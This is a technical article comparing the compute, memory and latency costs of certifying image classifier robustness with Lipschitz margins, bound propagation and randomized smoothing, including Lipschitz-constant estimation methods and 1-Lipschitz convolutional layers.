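# The Cost of Certifying Neural Network Robustness: Lipschitz Margins, Bound Propagation and Randomized Smoothing

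## What a robustness certificate is and how its cost is measured

A robustness certificate is a computed proof that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every change to its input up to a stated size. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Most defences against such inputs are empirical, meaning that they have been shown to work only against the attacks their designers tried, and stronger attacks often defeat them later. A certificate covers every attack within the stated size, including attacks that have not yet been developed.

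To prove robustness, some methods run the network once per image and others run it 100,000 times. Their guarantees also differ, so comparing the methods requires specifying exactly what each one proves and what counts as a cost.

### How big is a perturbation?

A perturbation is the difference $\delta$ between the altered input and the original. For an image it is a list of numbers, one for each colour value. Two ways of measuring its size dominate the field:

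$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same radius. A limit on the L-infinity norm caps the change to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value by the full radius at once. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and networks usually read it rescaled to between 0 and 1, which is why radii appear as fractions with a denominator of 255.

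Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that an L2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, or of about 25 levels in each of 100 pixels. L2 studies of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, usually use a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. This radius allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value, or of about 0.65 of a level in each of an image's 3,072 colour values, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

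The number 36 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which reported results for L-infinity perturbations of 2/255. It chose a corresponding L2 radius by matching the volumes of the two regions, using the rough conversion $\epsilon_2 = \sqrt{d/\pi}\,\epsilon_\infty$. This gives 36/255 if $d$ is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. But each pixel has three colour values, so $d$ should be 3,072, which gives about 62/255.

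*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that when an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball have the same volume, the share of that volume they have in common shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, so equal volume does not mean equal protection. On CIFAR-10, shifting every colour value by 2/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 111/255, three times the usual radius of 36/255. A certificate at 36/255 therefore does not guarantee robustness to L-infinity attacks of 2/255, and the radius is best read as a convention that lets L2 papers compare results with each other.

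### What a certificate establishes

Write $f(x)$ for the class that a classifier assigns to input $x$. A certificate at radius $r$ establishes that

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r.$$

Many methods return a certified radius instead of a yes or no. This radius is the perturbation size up to which the proof holds at the given input. Comparing it with the user's chosen $r$ gives the yes-or-no answer.

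A method is sound if it never certifies an input whose class some allowed perturbation could change, and complete if it certifies every input whose class no allowed perturbation can change. Suppose the smallest perturbation that changes an image's class has size 0.5, and a sound but incomplete method computes a certified radius of 0.3. The method certifies the image at radius 0.25 but not at 0.4, although the image is robust at both. When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the input may be fragile or the method may be too loose. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) uses the terms of diagnostic testing, in which a false positive is a certificate for a fragile input and a false negative is a failure to certify a robust one. Sound methods have no false positives, except that methods relying on random sampling allow one with a small probability that the user fixes in advance. Complete methods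 have no false negatives, but complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, so most methods that scale are incomplete.

The standard summary statistic is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and the method certifies at a chosen radius. For an incomplete method, it is a lower bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy at that radius, because the method fails to certify some inputs on which the classifier is robust.

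The "gets right" half of that definition matters because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran randomized smoothing at radius 0.14 on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It certified 70.06% of the images, but certified accuracy was 56.08%, so about one certificate in five was attached to a wrong answer. In the limiting case, a classifier that assigns every input to the same class can be certified everywhere, at any radius, even though it is useless.

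Being certifiable is also different from being robust. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which is easy to certify because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula. If the inputs lie close to the boundary, however, the certified radii will be tiny. Conversely, a network can be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it.

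### Three ways to get one

The first approach uses a network with a known Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. If the highest class score exceeds the next one by a wide enough margin, no small perturbation can close the gap. An ordinary run of the network already computes both scores.

Bound propagation starts from the whole set of allowed inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits on the values the network's activations could take. These limits must include every activation the allowed inputs can produce, but they may also include activations that none of those inputs produces, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

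Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the original network (the base classifier), and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to the classifier defined by this vote, called the smoothed classifier. The certified radius is larger when the vote is more lopsided.

### Counting the cost

The simplest unit of compute is the forward pass, one evaluation of the network on one input. A Lipschitz certificate takes one forward pass. For randomized smoothing, Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 per image, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives 100,000 as standard practice.

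Counts like these depend on which steps are included. Of the 2,000 passes, 50 were used to determine which class the smoothed classifier predicts and 1,950 to compute the certificate. Replacing the 1,950 with a single pass would reduce the passes for certification by a factor of 1,950, but the user still needs the prediction, so the total would fall from 2,000 to 51, a factor of about 39. Papers report both kinds of figure, and the end-to-end one is closer to the computation a user has to run.

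Forward passes also differ in how much computation they take. Cohen and colleagues used 100,100 of them per image on both of their datasets, but certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, which has larger images and for which they used a different network. Counting forward passes works worst for bound propagation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that bound propagation typically needs only one pass, but that this pass carries bounds instead of plain values and takes a great deal of time and memory.

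Memory use should therefore be measured separately, by its peak, because a job fails if it exceeds the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) at any moment. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, recorded the peak GPU memory that a model's data occupied during a run. Smoothing needs little memory, since the noisy copies can go through the network a few at a time. Bound propagation needs a lot, and Cullen and colleagues name its memory use as a limit on the size of network it can certify.

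Some of the computation is done once, after training, and its results are stored. The rest is repeated for every input. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), for example, computing the norms of the network's layers took between 2.8 and 192 seconds, depending on the network's width. Certifying each input then took between 0.5 and 4.1 milliseconds. For the widest network, 192 seconds is enough time to certify about 47,000 inputs, so the one-time computation takes up most of the total time for a test set of 10,000 images but a negligible share for ten million inputs.

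### Latency and throughput

Speed can mean latency, the time between submitting one input and getting its answer, or throughput, the number of inputs a system processes per second when it can batch them. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), a standard test suite for machine-learning hardware, measures the two in separate scenarios. One sends the system a single query at a time and records the delay, while the other supplies all the data at the start and counts samples per second.

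The two measures can rank methods differently on a GPU. A GPU performs thousands of operations at once, and a single small image leaves most of it idle. As an invented example, a network might take 5 milliseconds to classify one image on its own and 100 milliseconds to classify a batch of 1,000. With these timings, we can compare a one-pass certificate, smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies, and an iterative method whose 50 passes must run in sequence because each starts from the result of the last.

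| Method | Forward passes per image | Latency for one image | Throughput in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 5 ms | 10,000 images/s |
| Iterative, in sequence | 50 | 250 ms | 200 images/s |
| Smoothing, all copies at once | 1,000 | 100 ms | 10 images/s |

Smoothing answers a single request in less than half the time the iterative method takes, because its thousand copies are independent and run as one batch. On a large set of images it is twenty times slower than the iterative method, because each image's copies already fill the GPU. The one-pass method is fastest in both cases, but its lead over smoothing is 20 times for a single request and 1,000 times for a large set. A reported "speedup" could therefore be either figure unless the paper specifies which case was measured.

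Batching stops reducing the time per copy once the GPU is fully used. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify with 100,100, or 1.5 and 1.1 milliseconds per copy. Past the first hundred or so copies, time grew in proportion to the number of copies. Operation counts are also an unreliable guide to running time. Prach and colleagues found that a layer type that performs five convolutions instead of one took only about three times as long to train.

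### Certifying a test set, certifying a live system

Almost all published certification results come from offline evaluation. A researcher trains a network, certifies a fixed set of labelled test images, and reports certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which at 15 seconds each comes to about 42 hours on one GPU. For ImageNet they certified only a sample of 500 images, which comes to about 15 hours. These running times are tolerable because the researcher evaluates each network once and can split the work across machines. Latency hardly matters, since nobody is waiting for any particular image.

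In the standard deployment that Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, the system runs the certificate on each input as it arrives, acts on the prediction if the certificate succeeds at the required radius, and abstains otherwise. This computation recurs for as long as the system runs. Because the inputs are unlabeled, the operator can see how many are certified but cannot tell how many of those predictions are correct.

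A certificate can still help if the input was altered before it reached the system. If an attacker moved the original image by at most $r$, then the original lies within $r$ of the received image, so a certificate at radius $r$ around the received image guarantees that both get the same prediction. This depends on the attacker having stayed within $r$. Cullen and colleagues stress that an adversarial example can itself be certified if a larger perturbation has moved it well inside the wrong class, and that nothing in the certificate distinguishes this case from a clean input.

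Certifying every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera live with randomized smoothing would take 3,300 graphics cards of the kind Cohen and colleagues used, because each frame needs 110 seconds of GPU time. The noisy copies are independent, so the cards could split each frame's copies between them and reduce latency too. The obstacle is therefore the cost of the hardware more than any technical barrier. Using 2,000 copies instead of 100,100 cuts the requirement to about 66 cards but gives smaller certified radii. Newer hardware cuts the number of cards further. Prach and colleagues, considering counts of up to 100,000 copies, rule out smoothing for real-time use. A certificate that needs one forward pass adds almost no computation to running the classifier.

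## Certifying with a Lipschitz margin: one forward pass and a stored constant

A network computes a list of class scores $F(x)$ for an input $x$. If the network's Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm is $L$, a perturbation $\delta$ can move this list by a distance of at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The certified radius therefore depends on how far the list must move before another score can equal the highest.

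Let $m$ be the margin, and suppose a perturbation lowers the highest score by $a$ and raises a rival's score by $b$. The rival stays behind as long as $a+b<m$. These two changes alone move the list by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and for a given distance the sum $a+b$ is largest when the two changes are equal. Therefore

$$a+b \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

and no perturbation smaller than

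$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the prediction. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because an attacker can close the gap from both ends. Moving only the top score would take a distance of $m$, while moving both scores by $m/2$ takes only $m/\sqrt{2}$. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the same result geometrically: $m/\sqrt{2}$ is the distance from the list of scores to the nearest point where the top class ties with another.

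Suppose a network with $L=10$ gives three classes the scores 7, 4 and 3. The margin is 3, so the certified radius is $3/14.14$, or about 0.212. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, the scores can move a distance of at most 1.41. In the worst case, the top score falls from 7 to 6 and the runner-up rises from 4 to 5, so the prediction doesn't change. At a radius of 0.212, the two scores could tie at 5.5.

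The certificate comes from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018). Bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant already existed, including in the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", but Tsuzuku and colleagues used the margin to turn such a bound into a guaranteed radius for each input. The scores are taken before the softmax, the final step that converts them to probabilities. Brau and colleagues also state the formula for other norms. If both inputs and scores use the L-infinity norm, the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, because both scores can then move by the full amount.

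### Computing the constant once

The formula requires $L$ or an upper bound on it. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Most activation functions, including ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), have a constant of 1, so they don't change the product. The constant of each linear layer is its spectral norm.

The standard way to find a spectral norm is power iteration. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, it works as follows:

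1. Draw a random vector $u$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute $Wu$. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose $W^\top$, scale it to length 1, and use it as the new $u$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round turns $u$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, starting halfway between the axes gives successive estimates of 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. The estimates approach the true value of 3 from below, so stopping too early gives an $L$ that is too small and a certificate that may be false.

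Power iteration also works for convolutions, where writing out $W$ would be impractical. For example, a convolution that maps 64 channels of 32 by 32 values to 64 channels of the same size corresponds to a matrix with 4.3 billion entries. Power iteration needs only the products $Wu$ and $W^\top(Wu)$. Running the layer gives the first, and Tsuzuku and colleagues get the second from the automatic differentiation that training software already provides.

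They handle the other common components with a few rules. Batch normalization rescales activations by fixed factors once training is over, so they can merge it with the preceding convolution and measure the two as one linear layer. If two branches have constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, the combined constant is $L_1+L_2$ when the network adds their outputs and $\sqrt{L_1^2+L_2^2}$ when it concatenates them.

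Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants together gives a constant $L$ for the whole network, and the stored value $\sqrt{2}L$ remains valid until the weights change. For each new input, the system runs the network, subtracts the second-highest score from the highest, and divides the difference by $\sqrt{2}L$. Compared with ordinary classification, the extra work is finding the second-highest score, one subtraction and one division.

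### A constant for each pair of classes

The basic formula assumes that a perturbation can lower the top score and raise a rival's score as much as the network's overall Lipschitz constant allows. This is often too pessimistic. If the last layer gives two classes similar weights, most perturbations raise or lower both scores together and barely change the gap between them.

Let $L_h$ be a Lipschitz bound for everything before the last layer, and let $w_i$ be the last layer's weights for class $i$. The gap between the scores of the predicted class $j$ and class $i$ changes by at most $L_h\|w_j-w_i\|_2$ per unit of perturbation. The certified radius becomes

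$$r = \min_{i\ne j}\frac{F_j(x)-F_i(x)}{L_h\,\|w_j-w_i\|_2}.$$

This radius is never smaller than the basic one, since $\|w_j-w_i\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the last layer's spectral norm. Suppose the $L=10$ in the example above came from $L_h=5$ and a last layer with norm 2. If the top class's weights are at distance 1.6 from the runner-up's and 2.5 from the third class's, the two ratios are $3/8=0.375$ and $4/12.5=0.32$, so the radius rises from 0.212 to 0.32. The third class now determines the radius even though the runner-up has the higher score, so the minimum has to run over all the classes.

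The distances between weights are also computed only once. There are 45 of them for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand, which take about 2 megabytes to store. For each input, the system does one subtraction and one division per rival class, which is still negligible beside the forward pass. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) builds it into a training objective that directly rewards larger radii.

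### Training for a small constant

The arithmetic above works for nearly any network, but the radii are usually tiny for an ordinary one. Scaling the weights does not help, because doubling those in the last layer doubles both the margin and the constant. Training has to increase the ratio of the margin to the constant.

Tsuzuku and colleagues do this by adding $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$ to the score of every wrong class during training, where $c$ is the radius they want. The network then gets an input right only if it could also certify that input at radius $c$. This requires an up-to-date $L$ at every training step. Since the weights change little between steps, one round of power iteration, starting from the previous step's vector, is enough to update it. They estimate that this takes as much computation as adding one more image to each batch.

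On a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The gain was much smaller on a 16-layer network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the median radius was just over 0.029 and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. A modified version of the network reached a median above 0.08, but its accuracy dropped to 86%. The product of the layer norms can grow quickly in a deep network (ten layers with a norm of 1.5 give 58), which is one reason to build layers whose norm cannot exceed 1.

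*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output to the network that means "cannot certify". Its value is the highest score that any rival class could reach within the chosen radius, and the system abstains if this exceeds the top class's score. Training treats the added output as one more wrong answer, so a standard loss function penalizes uncertified inputs as it does misclassified ones.

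Training a CIFAR-10 network with the extra output gave an upper bound of 15.8 on its global Lipschitz constant, compared with about $10^7$ for a conventionally trained network. Under the basic formula, this reduces the margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255 from about two million to about 3.2. Certified accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 0% for the conventional network. The certificate takes little compute, but ordinary accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.0%.

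### Global and local bounds

The constant $L$ used so far is global. It bounds the slope everywhere in the input space, including regions where inputs look nothing like images. Certifying one input at radius $\epsilon$ only requires a bound on the slope within $\epsilon$ of that input. This local constant is never larger than the global one, and for a conventional network it can be far smaller.

A system that uses local bounds has to compute a new one for every input, and when it processes a batch, it has to hold a separate bound in memory for each image. Leino and colleagues point out that this limits how many images fit in a batch, and so reduces throughput. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, show how tight local bounds can be. Within a small region, many neurons can use only part of their activation function. Restricting each neuron to the slopes it can take there gives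 a bound that is close to the exact slope at the region's centre but valid only within that region.

Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, a global Lipschitz bound can certify as much as local bounds can. If some classifier can certify a finite set of inputs at radius $\epsilon$ using local constants, then another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those inputs and certifies all of them at the same radius using its global constant.

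Two certified inputs with different predictions must lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would be within $\epsilon$ of both and would need two different classes. To construct the new classifier, we divide the space into cells, one around each input, containing the points closer to it than to any other input in the set. The classifier's boundary consists of the walls between cells with different predictions, and its score is the distance to the nearest such wall. This distance changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so the global constant is 1. Because inputs with different predictions are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, every input in the set is more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary.

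This shows that a suitable function exists, which is a weak conclusion in practice. The construction memorizes a list of inputs and gives no guarantee for new ones. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a network, and that even if it did, the product of spectral norms might overstate its Lipschitz constant by too much for certification to succeed.

They measured how far training gets in practice by computing the upper bound and searching for the steepest slopes, both anywhere in the input space and close to the test images. The true global constant lies between the upper bound and the steepest slope found anywhere, which are the first two columns.

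| Network trained for certification | Global constant, upper bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope found near a test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

In the theorem's construction, the local and global constants are equal. Here, the slopes found near test images are between 6% and 35% of the global bound, so local bounds could still certify more. The global bound is also somewhat loose. If the CIFAR-10 network's true constant were the 11.0 found by search, certifying with that value would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%.

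Even so, in a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the global bound of Leino and colleagues gave a certified accuracy seven points higher than the 51.3% reached by the best earlier method that both trained and certified with local bounds. For networks trained to be certified, the quality of the training seems to have mattered more than the tightness of the bound.

### Estimating the constant of an ordinary network

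Many networks in use were never trained for certification. The obvious remedy for these networks is to replace the spectral-norm product with a tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constant. This would add no computation per input, since the new constant would also be computed once and stored.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 1, a ReLU follows, and the second layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the other by 3. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9. But no coordinate is multiplied by more than 3 in total, so the true constant is 3. The product is too large because it combines the largest stretch from each layer, even though the two layers apply those stretches to different coordinates.

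The product also ignores that ReLU and the other usual activations only have slopes between 0 and 1. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the product holds for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including ones that slope downwards.

LipSDP, the method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, exploits this. Compare the network's behaviour on two inputs. If a neuron's input changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta z$, a slope between 0 and 1 implies $\Delta z(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge 0$. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest $\rho$, together with a non-negative multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each neuron, such that

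$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta F\|^2-2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\;\ge\;0$$

for all possible values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. Since the sum cannot be negative, it follows that $\|\Delta F\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$, and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard solvers can solve to the global optimum. Deeper networks lead to a larger problem of the same type.

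In the two-coordinate example, LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gives exactly 3. A variant with one multiplier per layer takes less compute and gives 5. LipLT, a faster method that Fazlyab and colleagues proposed in 2023, splits each ReLU into a linear half and a remainder with Lipschitz constant 1/2, and gives 6. The original LipSDP paper also proposed a more accurate variant that links pairs of neurons, but ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, avoid it because later work found counterexamples.

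LipSDP scales poorly to large networks. On a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory, the version with one multiplier per neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, or 141 times as long for six times as many neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting a 500-layer network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' Lipschitz constants, but this brings back some of the looseness they wanted to remove.

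*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits the large problem into one small problem per layer and solves them in order. For $n$ layers of $m$ neurons, the paper gives a complexity of $O(n^4m^4)$ for LipSDP and $O(nm^4)$ for ECLipsE, so doubling the depth multiplies LipSDP's work by 16 and ECLipsE's by 2. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small problems with an explicit formula and takes $O(nm^3)$ time. The table gives the paper's running times on a 12-core laptop with 16 GB of memory, and each bound as a percentage of the spectral-norm product. All the networks had random weights.

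| Method | 20 layers of 80 neurons | 100 layers of 80 neurons | 50 layers of 300 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 303 s, 76.5% | over 15 min | over 30 min (in pieces) |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 125 s, 87.8% | over 15 min | 612 s, 89.9% (in pieces) |
| ECLipsE | 28 s, 76.5% | 157 s, 55.7% | over 30 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.05 s, 88.1% | 0.14 s, 75.1% | 1.3 s, 89.7% |

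Every certified radius becomes 1.3 times as large with a bound at 76.5% of the product, and 1.8 times as large with one at 55.7%. Wider networks gain less. With 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds and lowered the bound only to 91% of the product. Syed and Hu show that both ECLipsE-Fast and the product correspond to particular choices of LipSDP's multipliers, and they derive further formulas that improve on ECLipsE-Fast. They still describe scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open problem.

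Memory is the other constraint. In tests by ul Abdeen and colleagues, LipDiff, which reformulates the semidefinite program to run on GPUs, needed 60 GB to train a six-layer CIFAR-10 network and 117 GB for an 18-layer ImageNet network. Their method, RS-LMI, needed 0.24 GB and 5.4 GB. It was also faster on CIFAR-10, taking 1,102 seconds compared with 2,777 for LipDiff.

These figures are for training a network with a constraint on its Lipschitz constant, not for analysing a finished one. RS-LMI also gives up the tightness of LipSDP to save memory, because it treats each layer separately and checks its condition only in a small number of random directions. Ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer bound is the product of the spectral norms, and with the random check even that bound holds only with high probability. The ImageNet network trained with RS-LMI had a Lipschitz constant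 of about 65,000, so certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of roughly 13,000.

### Why a tight estimate is not enough

A better estimate of $L$ gives a more accurate measure of the network's robustness but doesn't change the network. Brau and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training pushes the decision boundary away from the inputs, so the network may have little robustness for a tighter bound to reveal.

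Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much of the shortfall comes from each source on their digit network. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the attacks they ran needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to succeed. The spectral-norm product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, which accounts for most of the difference. Even with an exact global constant, the typical radius would have been at most about 0.5. Training for the certificate raised the median certified radius to 1.02, still using the crude spectral-norm product.

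How much a tighter Lipschitz estimate could help depends on the dataset and the radius. Leino and colleagues tested their conventionally trained networks with projected gradient descent, which searches for a harmful perturbation step by step. No sound method can certify a network above its accuracy under attack. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the conventional network kept 96.9% accuracy under attack but had a certified accuracy of 0%, so a tighter bound could have raised certified accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the conventional network's accuracy under attack was 31.9%, so even an exact Lipschitz constant could not have certified more than that. The network trained for certification reached a certified accuracy of 58.4% there, using only a product of spectral norms as its bound.

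## What 1-Lipschitz layers cost to train and run

A layer is 1-Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two inputs. A network made only of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so its certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and there is no need to estimate a constant after training. Most of the computation needed for certification happens during training instead, because an ordinary weight update can push a layer's norm above 1 and the training method has to keep enforcing the limit.

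Brau and colleagues classify the methods by where they impose this limit. Some add a penalty to the loss that grows with the difference between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix. The penalty encourages the weights to meet the limit but doesn't enforce it, so a trained layer can still have a norm above 1. Most methods instead train unconstrained parameters and use a fixed formula to convert them into weights that always satisfy the limit. During training, every forward pass must apply the formula to every layer, and every backward pass must differentiate through it. A few recent methods build the limit into the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

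Convolutions make this harder because the bound applies to the full matrix that a convolution represents, and making the small kernel orthogonal does not make that matrix orthogonal. (An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector.) Researchers have proposed many solutions, which differ greatly in the computing resources they need.

### How seven layers enforce the bound

Prach and colleagues compared seven convolutional layers that build the limit into the parameters.

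AOL, the almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, starts from an unconstrained matrix $P$ and multiplies its $i$-th column by

$$d_i = \Big(\sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The sum measures how much column $i$ overlaps with all the columns, including itself. For example, the matrix with columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ has a spectral norm of 1.62, and the formula reduces it to exactly 1 by scaling the columns by $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{3}$.

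CPL, the convex potential layer, computes

$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is usually ReLU. The subtracted term is a gradient-descent step on a convex function, and a step of this size never moves two points further apart. Power iteration supplies the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$. SLL, short for SDP-based Lipschitz layer, has the same form but replaces the spectral norm with AOL's rescaling.

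Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) builds a $k\times k$ kernel from $2k-1$ small matrices. It makes each matrix orthogonal by repeatedly replacing $A$ with $A\,(I+\tfrac12(I-A^\top A))$, then combines the matrices so that the whole convolution is orthogonal. Each round of replacement moves the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its main directions, closer to 1. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one round, 0.87 after two and 0.98 after three.

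Cayley and LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) both use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into spatial frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, so the convolution is orthogonal if each of these matrices is. The Cayley layer computes $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$, which is orthogonal when $A$ is skew-symmetric ($A^\top=-A$). LOT computes $V(V^\top V)^{-1/2}$, using ten rounds of Newton's method to approximate the inverse square root.

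SOC, the skew orthogonal convolution, applies the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution $L$:

$$x + Lx + \frac{L^2x}{2!} + \frac{L^3x}{3!} + \dots$$

The full series is exactly orthogonal. In practice the layer computes the first 5 terms during training and the first 12 afterwards.

### Work on the input and work on the weights

Each 1-Lipschitz layer has to process its input, as any layer does, and also convert its free parameters into valid weights. For a batch of $b$ images with $s \times s$ positions and $c$ channels, a standard convolution with a $k \times k$ kernel takes $C=bs^2c^2k^2$ multiplications, each with an addition. The second and third columns of the table give the leading terms that Prach and colleagues derived, where $t$ is a layer's number of internal iterations.

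The last two columns apply the formulas to one layer with 16-by-16 images, 256 channels and a 3-by-3 kernel. They show the computation on the weights as a multiple of the computation for a standard convolution of the same batch, assuming 3 iterations for BCOP and 10 for LOT.

| Layer | Work on the input | Work on the weights | Weight work, batch of 256 | Weight work, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
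| Standard | $C$ | none | 0 | 0 |
| AOL | $C$ | $c^3k^4$ | 0.035 | 9 |
| BCOP | $C$ | $c^3kt+c^3k^3$ | 0.016 | 4 |
| CPL | $2C$ | $s^2c^2k^2$ | 0.004 | 1 |
| SLL | $2C$ | $c^3k^4$ | 0.035 | 9 |
| SOC | $tC$ | $c^2k^2t$ | negligible | small |
| Cayley | $bs^2c^2$ | $s^2c^3$ | 0.11 | 28 |
| LOT | $bs^2c^2$ | $4s^2c^3t$ | 4.4 | 1,138 |

For AOL, the standard convolution takes $256\times65{,}536\times9$, or about 151 million, multiplications per image. The rescaling takes $256^3\times81$, or about 1.36 billion, per batch, regardless of batch size. This adds 3.5% to the number of multiplications for a batch of 256 images, but for a single image it is nine times as many as the convolution takes.

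The weights stop changing when training ends, so the operator can convert them once and store the result. A system that certifies images one at a time and recomputes the weights for each would do about ten times the work of an ordinary network in this layer. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) shows that AOL's rescaling can be merged into the kernel, which leaves a standard convolution. Certification takes one ordinary forward pass only if the software stores the converted weights. According to the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024), the original Cayley code repeated its computationally heavy conversion even when the network was only making predictions.

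Storing the weights avoids recomputing them but doesn't reduce the work of applying each layer to its input. CPL and SLL still need two convolutions per layer, and Cayley and LOT still have to transform each input to the Fourier domain and back. Brau and colleagues identify SOC as the exception that can't use caching, because it evaluates its series on each input and has no finished kernel to store. A single kernel that reproduced twelve successive 3-by-3 convolutions would have to cover 25 by 25 positions, which is more than the whole 16-by-16 image in the example.

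### Training time and memory

Prach and colleagues tested all seven layers with the same convolutional architecture, loss function and optimizer. They used the MaxMin activation function, which sorts each pair of values, larger first. Like ReLU, it is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards less information. They trained networks of four sizes on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64 images in 200 classes) and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, at 256 by 256).

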